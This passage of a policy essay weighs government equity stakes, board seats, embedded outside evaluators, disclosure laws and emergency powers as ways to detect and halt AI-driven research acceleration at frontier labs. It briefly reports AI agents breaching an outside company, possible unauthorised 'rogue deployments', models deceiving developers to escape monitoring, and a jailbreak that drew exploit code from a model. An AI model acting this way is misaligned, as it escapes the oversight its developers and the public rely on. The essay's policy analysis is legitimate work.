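In the first years, the payments might have the opposite effect. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from company dividends. It also reports that Sanders conceded many AI firms don't yet make a profit. Private shareholders would own the other half of the stock and receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to distribute $700 billion to pay the fund $350 billion. That is more than the nearly $600 billion that the Congressional Research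 Service expects investors and companies to put into AI in the United States in 2026.

A commission that insisted on the full payment would take cash that the labs might have spent on data centres, and so might slow them down unintentionally. If it wanted larger payments later instead, the labs could keep the money and build the data centres.

According to Sanders's summary, if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, because people who had come to rely on the payments would still feel the loss.

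### What other government stakes bring

OpenAI has discussed giving the government a much smaller stake. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a June report that White House officials had been talking to Altman for more than a year about public equity, which OpenAI would donate. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that when Altman met Sanders that month, Altman supported the general idea but not the 50% threshold. Sanders's team wanted 50% so that the public would have a say in decisions.

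In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the Trump administration a 5% stake. According to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), OpenAI had also proposed that its American rivals each give 5%, but it was unclear whether they would agree. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stake would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion, and that the deal would probably need an act of Congress.

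None of these reports mentions a board seat, a veto or access to research. A stake with 5% of the votes could block almost nothing. It would also create little conflict of interest over a halt, because paying out 5% of the value of the OpenAI shares alone each year would come to about $6 a person.

The stake could still affect how officials treat the company. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, raises the possibility that Altman wants to befriend the president or win government contracts. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them, as cited in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The government already buys from these companies, taxes them and investigates them. DeHaven's objection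 applies more strongly to the 50% stake Sanders proposes, but that stake would at least come with voting rights.

The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details of its talks with AI companies as of July. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a deal.

Donors have meanwhile planned gifts of money and stock to Trump Accounts, a government-backed savings scheme for children. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes how officials had considered putting AI shares into the accounts before the summer's dispute over Anthropic's models. On 20 November, Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026) reported a planned donation. Ten days later, Revell's *Trump Accounts explained* (2026) described a plan by Elon Musk and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, to give two SpaceX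 shares to every active account. That plan would give millions of children a small stake in a frontier lab's parent company, but officials would learn nothing new about the lab's research.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is also financial. The administration acquired about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion in 2025, and *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) puts the stake's value at five times that a year later. Intel announced at the time that the government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Wilkins and Tucker want public equity to give people a say in how companies use AI, which the Intel deal was written to avoid.

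US Steel is the best American example of a government veto. The government received a golden share as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company (IANS, 2026). US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cut its promised investment or close certain plants early, and the president can also appoint a director. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected and pointed to these powers.

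That veto worked because closing a steel plant is slow and public, so workers hear about it and officials know which decision to block. A golden share in a lab could let the government veto training runs above a set size or the release of a new model to research staff, but a lab could do either without anyone outside noticing. To be useful, the share would need to come with a duty on the lab to notify officials in advance.

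| Stake | Information | Veto | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | What the fund's directors learn, with no clear right to pass it on | Half the shareholder votes, but no direct veto over research | About $350 billion a year, if the companies can pay it |
| OpenAI's offer | None reported | None reported | Shares worth about $42.6 billion |
| Intel | None | None | Shares bought for $8.9 billion, later worth about five times as much |
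| US Steel | What one director learns | Listed decisions, such as early plant closures | None |
| SpaceX gift to children | None for officials | None | Two shares for each active account |

### Government directors before AI

Governments have put directors on private boards for more than 150 years, with mostly discouraging results. Congress gave the Union Pacific Railroad two government directors in 1862 and raised the number to five in 1864. Although these directors had to answer the Secretary of the Interior's questions about the company's management, the railroad's insiders hired Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled, and overpaid it enormously. The House later censured James Brooks, a congressman who had also been a government director, over his dealings in Crédit Mobilier shares.

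The three presidential appointees on the board of Comsat, the satellite company, had the reverse problem. The 1962 law that created their seats gave them no separate duties and did not require them to report to anyone, so they had little basis for acting differently from the other 12 directors.

The president appointed five directors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae to one-year terms, on a board that grew to 18. In 2004 the company's regulator found serious accounting violations, and Fannie Mae later reduced its reported past profits by about $6.3 billion. The president's directors had not exposed the problem. The Bush administration stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008. The government used the regulator's powers to take control of Fannie Mae during the financial crisis.

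Wilkins and Tucker cite Volkswagen, in which the German state of Lower Saxony owns a large stake, as an example of public ownership that helps keep jobs at home. But a state director may know little about what the company is doing. Lower Saxony's premier was on Volkswagen's supervisory board in 2015, when US regulators revealed that the company had programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. He said he had learned about it from the news.

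At Fannie Mae and Volkswagen, people whose job was to check the company discovered the wrongdoing. Executives who are hiding something will leave it out of the papers they give directors. These cases weaken the argument for seeking a board seat mainly to get evidence that AI is accelerating. They are less relevant to a lab that reports its results honestly but disagrees with officials about what to do.

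In China, state-backed funds have bought stakes of about 1% in Chinese subsidiaries of technology companies such as ByteDance and Weibo, with the right to appoint a director. At ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, the state's director took one of three board seats. These stakes, often called "special management shares", are best known as a way to supervise online content. The Congressional Research Service reports that Chinese government investments in AI firms often come with rights over certain decisions.

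A 1% stake is influential in China because the company already has to obey the state. Officials can withdraw licences, remove apps from stores and punish executives whether or not the state owns shares. The state's director gives officials earlier warning and a regular way to make their wishes known. If an American government copied the stake without the regulatory power, its director would be much weaker.

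### Whom a state director works for

A state director who found evidence of acceleration might have no right to tell the state. Under Delaware law, directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever appointed them, and this normally includes keeping the company's secrets. If a director learned at a board meeting that the lab's research was going twice as fast as a month earlier, telling the other directors would be part of the job, but telling the Department of Commerce could be a breach of duty.

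Delaware courts have been more flexible about directors who openly represent an investor, and have held that the investor can generally see the same information as its director. But a board can restrict this access by agreement, set up a committee that leaves the director out, or withhold information once the investor and the company are clearly opponents. A government considering a halt might become such an opponent, and the company could then start to exclude the state's director when the government most needed the evidence.

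Sanders's bill would let the fund's directors put its public goals ahead of profit and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic already have some of this freedom, because both companies are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The bill would go much further, since a fund director could vote for a halt even if it ruined the company's finances.

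It contains no express permission to pass confidential findings to the commission. A director could argue that reporting a dangerous result promotes public safety and is therefore protected. The company could answer that the clause covers only how directors vote, not what they disclose. A court might take months to settle the dispute. The commission's annual report on its work in boardrooms would have to omit important information the company had not made public, so the public would probably not hear of the result either.

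Congress could remove the doubt with a clause that named an official to receive safety evidence and protected any director who supplied it. Union Pacific's government directors had a similar channel in the 1860s, so the clause would not be enough by itself. It might also lead executives to discuss alarming results in management meetings and give the directors only a summary, because anything they told the board could reach a regulator within the hour.

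The law could require executives to give the board raw experiment logs as well as summaries, on a fixed schedule. But it could also require them to send the same logs to a regulator, even if the government owned no shares.

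## The case for keeping labs private and opening them to outsiders

The government may not need a share in a lab if the law can require the lab to send its experiment logs to a regulator. Two camps would keep labs private, though they agree on little else. One distrusts state control of technology in general, and the other wants strict oversight by a body that neither runs the lab nor profits from it.

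In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute in June 2026, Adam Thierer rejects full government ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He describes markets as a discovery process in which firms try rival ideas and find out which work. He argues that officials who co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects this to hurt competition and innovation. He would address worries about AI through broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation instead.

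These are good reasons to doubt that a government would run a lab well. But Thierer is mostly answering people who want a share of AI's wealth or control over its direction, and he says little about how anyone would stop a lab. A lab that pauses alone loses customers to competitors that keep improving their models. General regulation could change that only if it covered the work labs do before they sell anything.

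The second camp includes people who test models for a living. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of giving outsiders the finished model shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo's example is from the summer, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose too early in development for any test of a finished model to catch it.

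Separate oversight has two advantages over ownership. An inspector with no shares loses no money when a lab stops, whereas Sanders's fund could lose billions. One inspector can also compare several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (ones running without the company's permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down.

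### What officials receive now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The order rules out any reading that would create a licence or a compulsory check before release.

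A lab that declines faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues think it could be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts. The bigger gap is in the tests, under which a model that was excellent at designing experiments but mediocre at hacking might never qualify as covered. Even for a covered model, the 30 days come just before wider release, when the lab may already have been using it for research for months.

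California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is compulsory and covers developers' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

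A sudden jump in research speed isn't an incident under SB 53. Incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Acceleration might appear in a quarterly summary, but the lab writes both the assessment and the summary, so officials would again be relying on a self-interested adviser.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, who could in principle bring officials raw evidence the same day. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who notices only that experiments are finishing twice as fast might not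 hold a job that qualifies, and would struggle to identify a specific danger.

### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

Embedded evaluators have near-employee access, so they don't have to wait for the lab to write a summary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to admit them and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team a month later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

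Anthropic compares these outsiders to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

Anthropic's second partner is the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture earns money partly by helping businesses use AI, so it may have more to lose from an unfavorable evaluation than a nonprofit does.

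OpenAI signed up four assessors in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

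Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

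Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it breaks Altman's September promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers. For anyone worried about a feedback loop, the choice of topics matters more than the limits on access. None of the four assignments covers how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, so the assessors could find the models well behaved even if the pace of that research doubled.

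| Channel | What it can reveal | How soon | Who can hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before wider release | The lab, by declining, or the government, by classifying the results |
| SB 53 reports | Risks from internal use, and serious incidents | Usually every three months; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | The lab, which writes them |
| SB 53 whistleblowers | Whatever the employee knows | Possibly the same day | The employee, by staying silent |
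| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, documents and staff opinion | Weeks or months for a published study | Anthropic, by redacting or ending access |
| OpenAI's assessors | Alignment and monitoring | Pilots of six weeks to four months | OpenAI, by redacting, declining to confirm or ending access |

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of whether outsiders can detect acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

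METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help.

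The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Thierer doesn't mention this comparison between developers, but it supports his case for a competitive market, because a single national lab would have had no domestic rivals to compare itself with.

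METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in an August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

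This is some of the first direct evidence that a lab's public account can give officials too mild an impression. Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its private estimate, but nobody outside the lab could have known from it how close that estimate was to the threshold. Outsiders learned this without any change in the lab's ownership.

METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic wrote the threshold itself and can also change it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an update to the threshold.

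An earlier review shows how weak a lab's evidence can be even when its conclusion is right. In February Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had already passed most of the company's autonomy tests. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the report.

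The harshest verdict concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, there is less reason to expect it to stay low as research accelerates.

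Jurkovic and colleagues, all from METR, based their review only on the internal report and did not have the new embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it was published uncut.

### Evidence that stopped at METR

Anthropic used its redaction rights much more heavily on the acceleration study. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. For this study it could cut any non-public information, not just the preset categories it announced in October. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

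On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. The company refused a week later. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make them hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition with each other ahead of public safety.

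Anthropic's reason for not publishing has some force, because a published recipe for faster research could speed up every lab. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a confidential copy. A handful of METR staff have seen the evidence, but an elected committee that wants to judge the risk has not. Unless the company is legally ordered to share the evidence, it still decides who sees it.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that giving METR more access would not fix this. She thinks people are talking about auditing too early. A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Researchers can't develop one if they have to take an evaluator's judgement on trust. METR's own study supports her view, since METR and Anthropic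 looked at the same evidence and both remained very unsure how to interpret it.

### Limits proposed by the labs

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs restrain themselves by agreeing on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

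Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment. If the fragments that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For four fragments with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model's uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely options.

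A limit based on perplexity could apply before a lab had a finished model to use in its own research, because labs can calculate perplexity while a model is still training. An inspector with access to the model could check the lab's result on a text the lab had never seen.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Such a limit might therefore have missed the 2024 speed-up in Epoch AI's index.

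The proposal resembles the cap in Ottaviani's model, except that the labs, rather than officials, would set the cap and agree among themselves when to raise it. Someone outside the labs would need the power to reject their agreement.

Anthropic has moved closer to accepting that. It supports the bill that Ackerman criticizes, which would let regulators block the release of a sufficiently dangerous model. Blocking a release would not restrict internal use, but in early December Amodei also published five principles for AI safety legislation. White says these include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, to keep people involved in AI development.

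A speed limit on AI progress addresses a feedback loop directly, but enforcing it requires an agreed way to measure that progress. Suppose the legal maximum were twice the old rate. Anthropic would have been just under the limit on METR's main benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, well under it on the estimate of 1.4 that included all developers, and far over it on the analysis that gave 2.9. Either side in a legal dispute could have cited a credible estimate. A workable law would have to specify the method and the data in advance, and require the lab to keep records that an inspector could use to repeat the calculation.

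### Giving the findings consequences

METR cannot order Anthropic to stop anything. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The rules for financial auditors would probably exclude some of those staff.

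METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in public that the company's evidence was inadequate, so its reviews are not those of a captured auditor. The point about authority is harder to answer, because bank examiners enter by right and are backed by a regulator's powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic could end the arrangement just when the evidence became alarming. Even without a threat, evaluators who want to keep their access may hesitate to report a finding that would cost the company billions.

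A statute could make outside access a condition of training models above a certain size, so that evaluators no longer need a lab's invitation. It could also forbid a lab to dismiss its evaluators without a regulator's consent, and pay them from a levy on all labs. Finally, it could specify what must happen after a bad finding, as some financial laws already do. Under a 1995 US law, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that management won't correct must report it to the company's board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the commission, even if the auditor resigns.

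The same could apply to evidence of acceleration. Evaluators who concluded that research had accelerated past a legal threshold would have one day to inform the regulator. The training run or internal deployment would pause automatically, and a named official would have, say, three weeks to lift the pause or extend it. The evaluators would trigger the pause, but the official would decide how long it lasted, because that decision should rest with someone the public can hold to account. METR's study took about 12 weeks from arrival to publication. In that time, a lab moving at twice its old pace would make what used to be 24 weeks of progress, so the duty to report would have to begin when evaluators reach their finding, not when they finish the study.

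Banking law goes further and requires the regulator to act. Since 1991, US regulators have had to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls. If a bank's tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to put it into receivership or justify another course. Congress wanted to stop officials from waiting and hoping, as they had during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

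That rule didn't save Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had inside access and legal authority, but they were slow to intervene, and the bank's capital ratios never fell far enough to force them to act. The failure is also a problem for supporters of a merger, because the supervisors already had both the evidence and the authority. A law for AI labs would need a second trigger that didn't depend on a single measurement, such as a written warning from the evaluators that automatically starts a short pause.

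## Can a government stop a lab it does not own?

A law that pauses a training run after a bad finding works only if the government can make a private company obey. If governments can already do that, owning a lab adds little to their power to stop it, and the case for a merger rests mainly on the evidence that ownership would give them. The best test so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after launch.

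### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests connected with hacking, while Mythos 5 refused fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend their systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report on these findings reached the government.

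Accounts of what happened next differ. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's side from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, unless they were permanent US residents. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable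 way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for every customer.

Anthropic obeyed the directive and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially halt all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could write the same exploit.

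Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down. But it named the models it had tested, which gave Amazon and the government a specific claim to dispute. Amazon's warning also deserves some weight, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown. Perhaps the safeguards did have a hole, but it exposed nothing very dangerous.

The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in the talks. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

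By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the government's testers
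- quick warning of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse
- dedicated staff and computing power for joint security research
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier labs

None of the four mentions how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The government gained an earlier look at finished models but no new right to see or stop a feedback loop.

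### What the order could and could not reach

The Commerce Department got a product shut down worldwide three days after its launch, well within the roughly 18 days officials would have to act if research had sped up tenfold.

But officials had advantages in June that they would lack with a feedback loop. Fable 5 was on sale, so Amazon could test it without asking Anthropic for anything, whereas no outside company could test Anthropic's experiment logs that way. Officials did less checking than they might have. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, though he would not confirm or deny the call. Rep. Liccardo's office had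 already asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice steps in the statute it was using.

The legal route also limited what the order could cover. Export control law lets the government require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The government can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, in private and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never this broadly.

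Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, so it is a poor fit for cutting off civilian users in Canada, such as paralegals.

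It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. The department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, because the customer never receives the software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with much effort, from the version a computer runs, and the deemed export rule does not cover that version.

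The government's theory, even if a court accepted it, would not cover most of what a lab does in private, because American staff who train a model in an American data centre transfer nothing to a foreigner. The June order did bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Mayer Brown thinks a broad reading could require licences for foreign staff who develop or maintain AI systems. That could badly slow work at a lab with many foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that it might also remove the people needed to fix whatever had alarmed the government.

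This kind of control would weaken as a lab automated its research, because an AI agent running on an American company's servers is not a foreign national. If agents were doing most of the experiments, a lab could lose all its foreign researchers and still keep much of its pace, just when officials would most want to stop it.

The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic's systems did not check customers' nationality. If they had, Americans could have kept using Fable 5. A lab that verified nationality before the next order would lose only its foreign customers.

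### A law for making things

President Trump says the government already has the power it needs to control dangerous AI, and points to the Defense Production Act. Experts reply that nobody has tried using this law on a frontier model (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the act's powers. One part lets the government collect information, and President Biden based his 2023 reporting rules on it. Another lets the government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, which it does routinely. The most sweeping part lets the president force companies to accept contracts, and lets him "allocate materials,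 services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Rozenshtein wrote because the defence secretary had just threatened to use these compulsory powers against Anthropic in a dispute over military contracts.

The government could slow training by placing a priority order large enough to take chips away from it. If a lab used half its chips to serve customers and half to train its next model, a defence order that needed 70% of the chips would take two-fifths of the training chips even if the lab cut off every customer. But officials would need a real use for all that computing, and the chips would still be running frontier AI.

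The allocation power comes closer to letting the government stop a lab. Under the Commerce Department's regulations for the act, officials can issue directives ordering a company to stop producing something or to stop using a facility. Taken literally, this could cover a data centre in the middle of a training run. But the regulations reserve allocation mainly for shortages that priority orders can't fix. Officials worried that a lab was using its computing power for something dangerous would have to argue instead that computing power was too scarce for the lab to keep.

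Judges might not accept that use of the allocation power. Presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, and Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on the principle that agencies can't claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. A lab might also argue that the First Amendment protects training a model as a form of expression, a question no court has settled.

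The act can also expire. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that it has always needed periodic renewal, and Taxpayers for Common Sense records that it lapsed in October and November 2025. Phillips reported in September that it was due to expire again in December 2026. One renewal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit the president's control of the general distribution of any material in the civilian market to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. If a court counted computing power as a "material", a year would be ample for a safety pause but not for a long halt.

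### Truman and the steel mills

A president might try to act without a statute authorizing it. Harry Truman did so in April 1952, when a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the power to seize the mills.

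Courts still rely on a separate opinion in that case by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had decided five years earlier not to give presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

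A president who wanted to seize a frontier lab today would have less law to rely on than Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The Defense Production Act then still contained a power to requisition property, though Truman did not use it for the mills. Congress let that power lapse the next year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Some narrower seizure laws survive, including one from 1948 for plants that refuse military orders, but Congress wrote them to get supplies for the armed forces.

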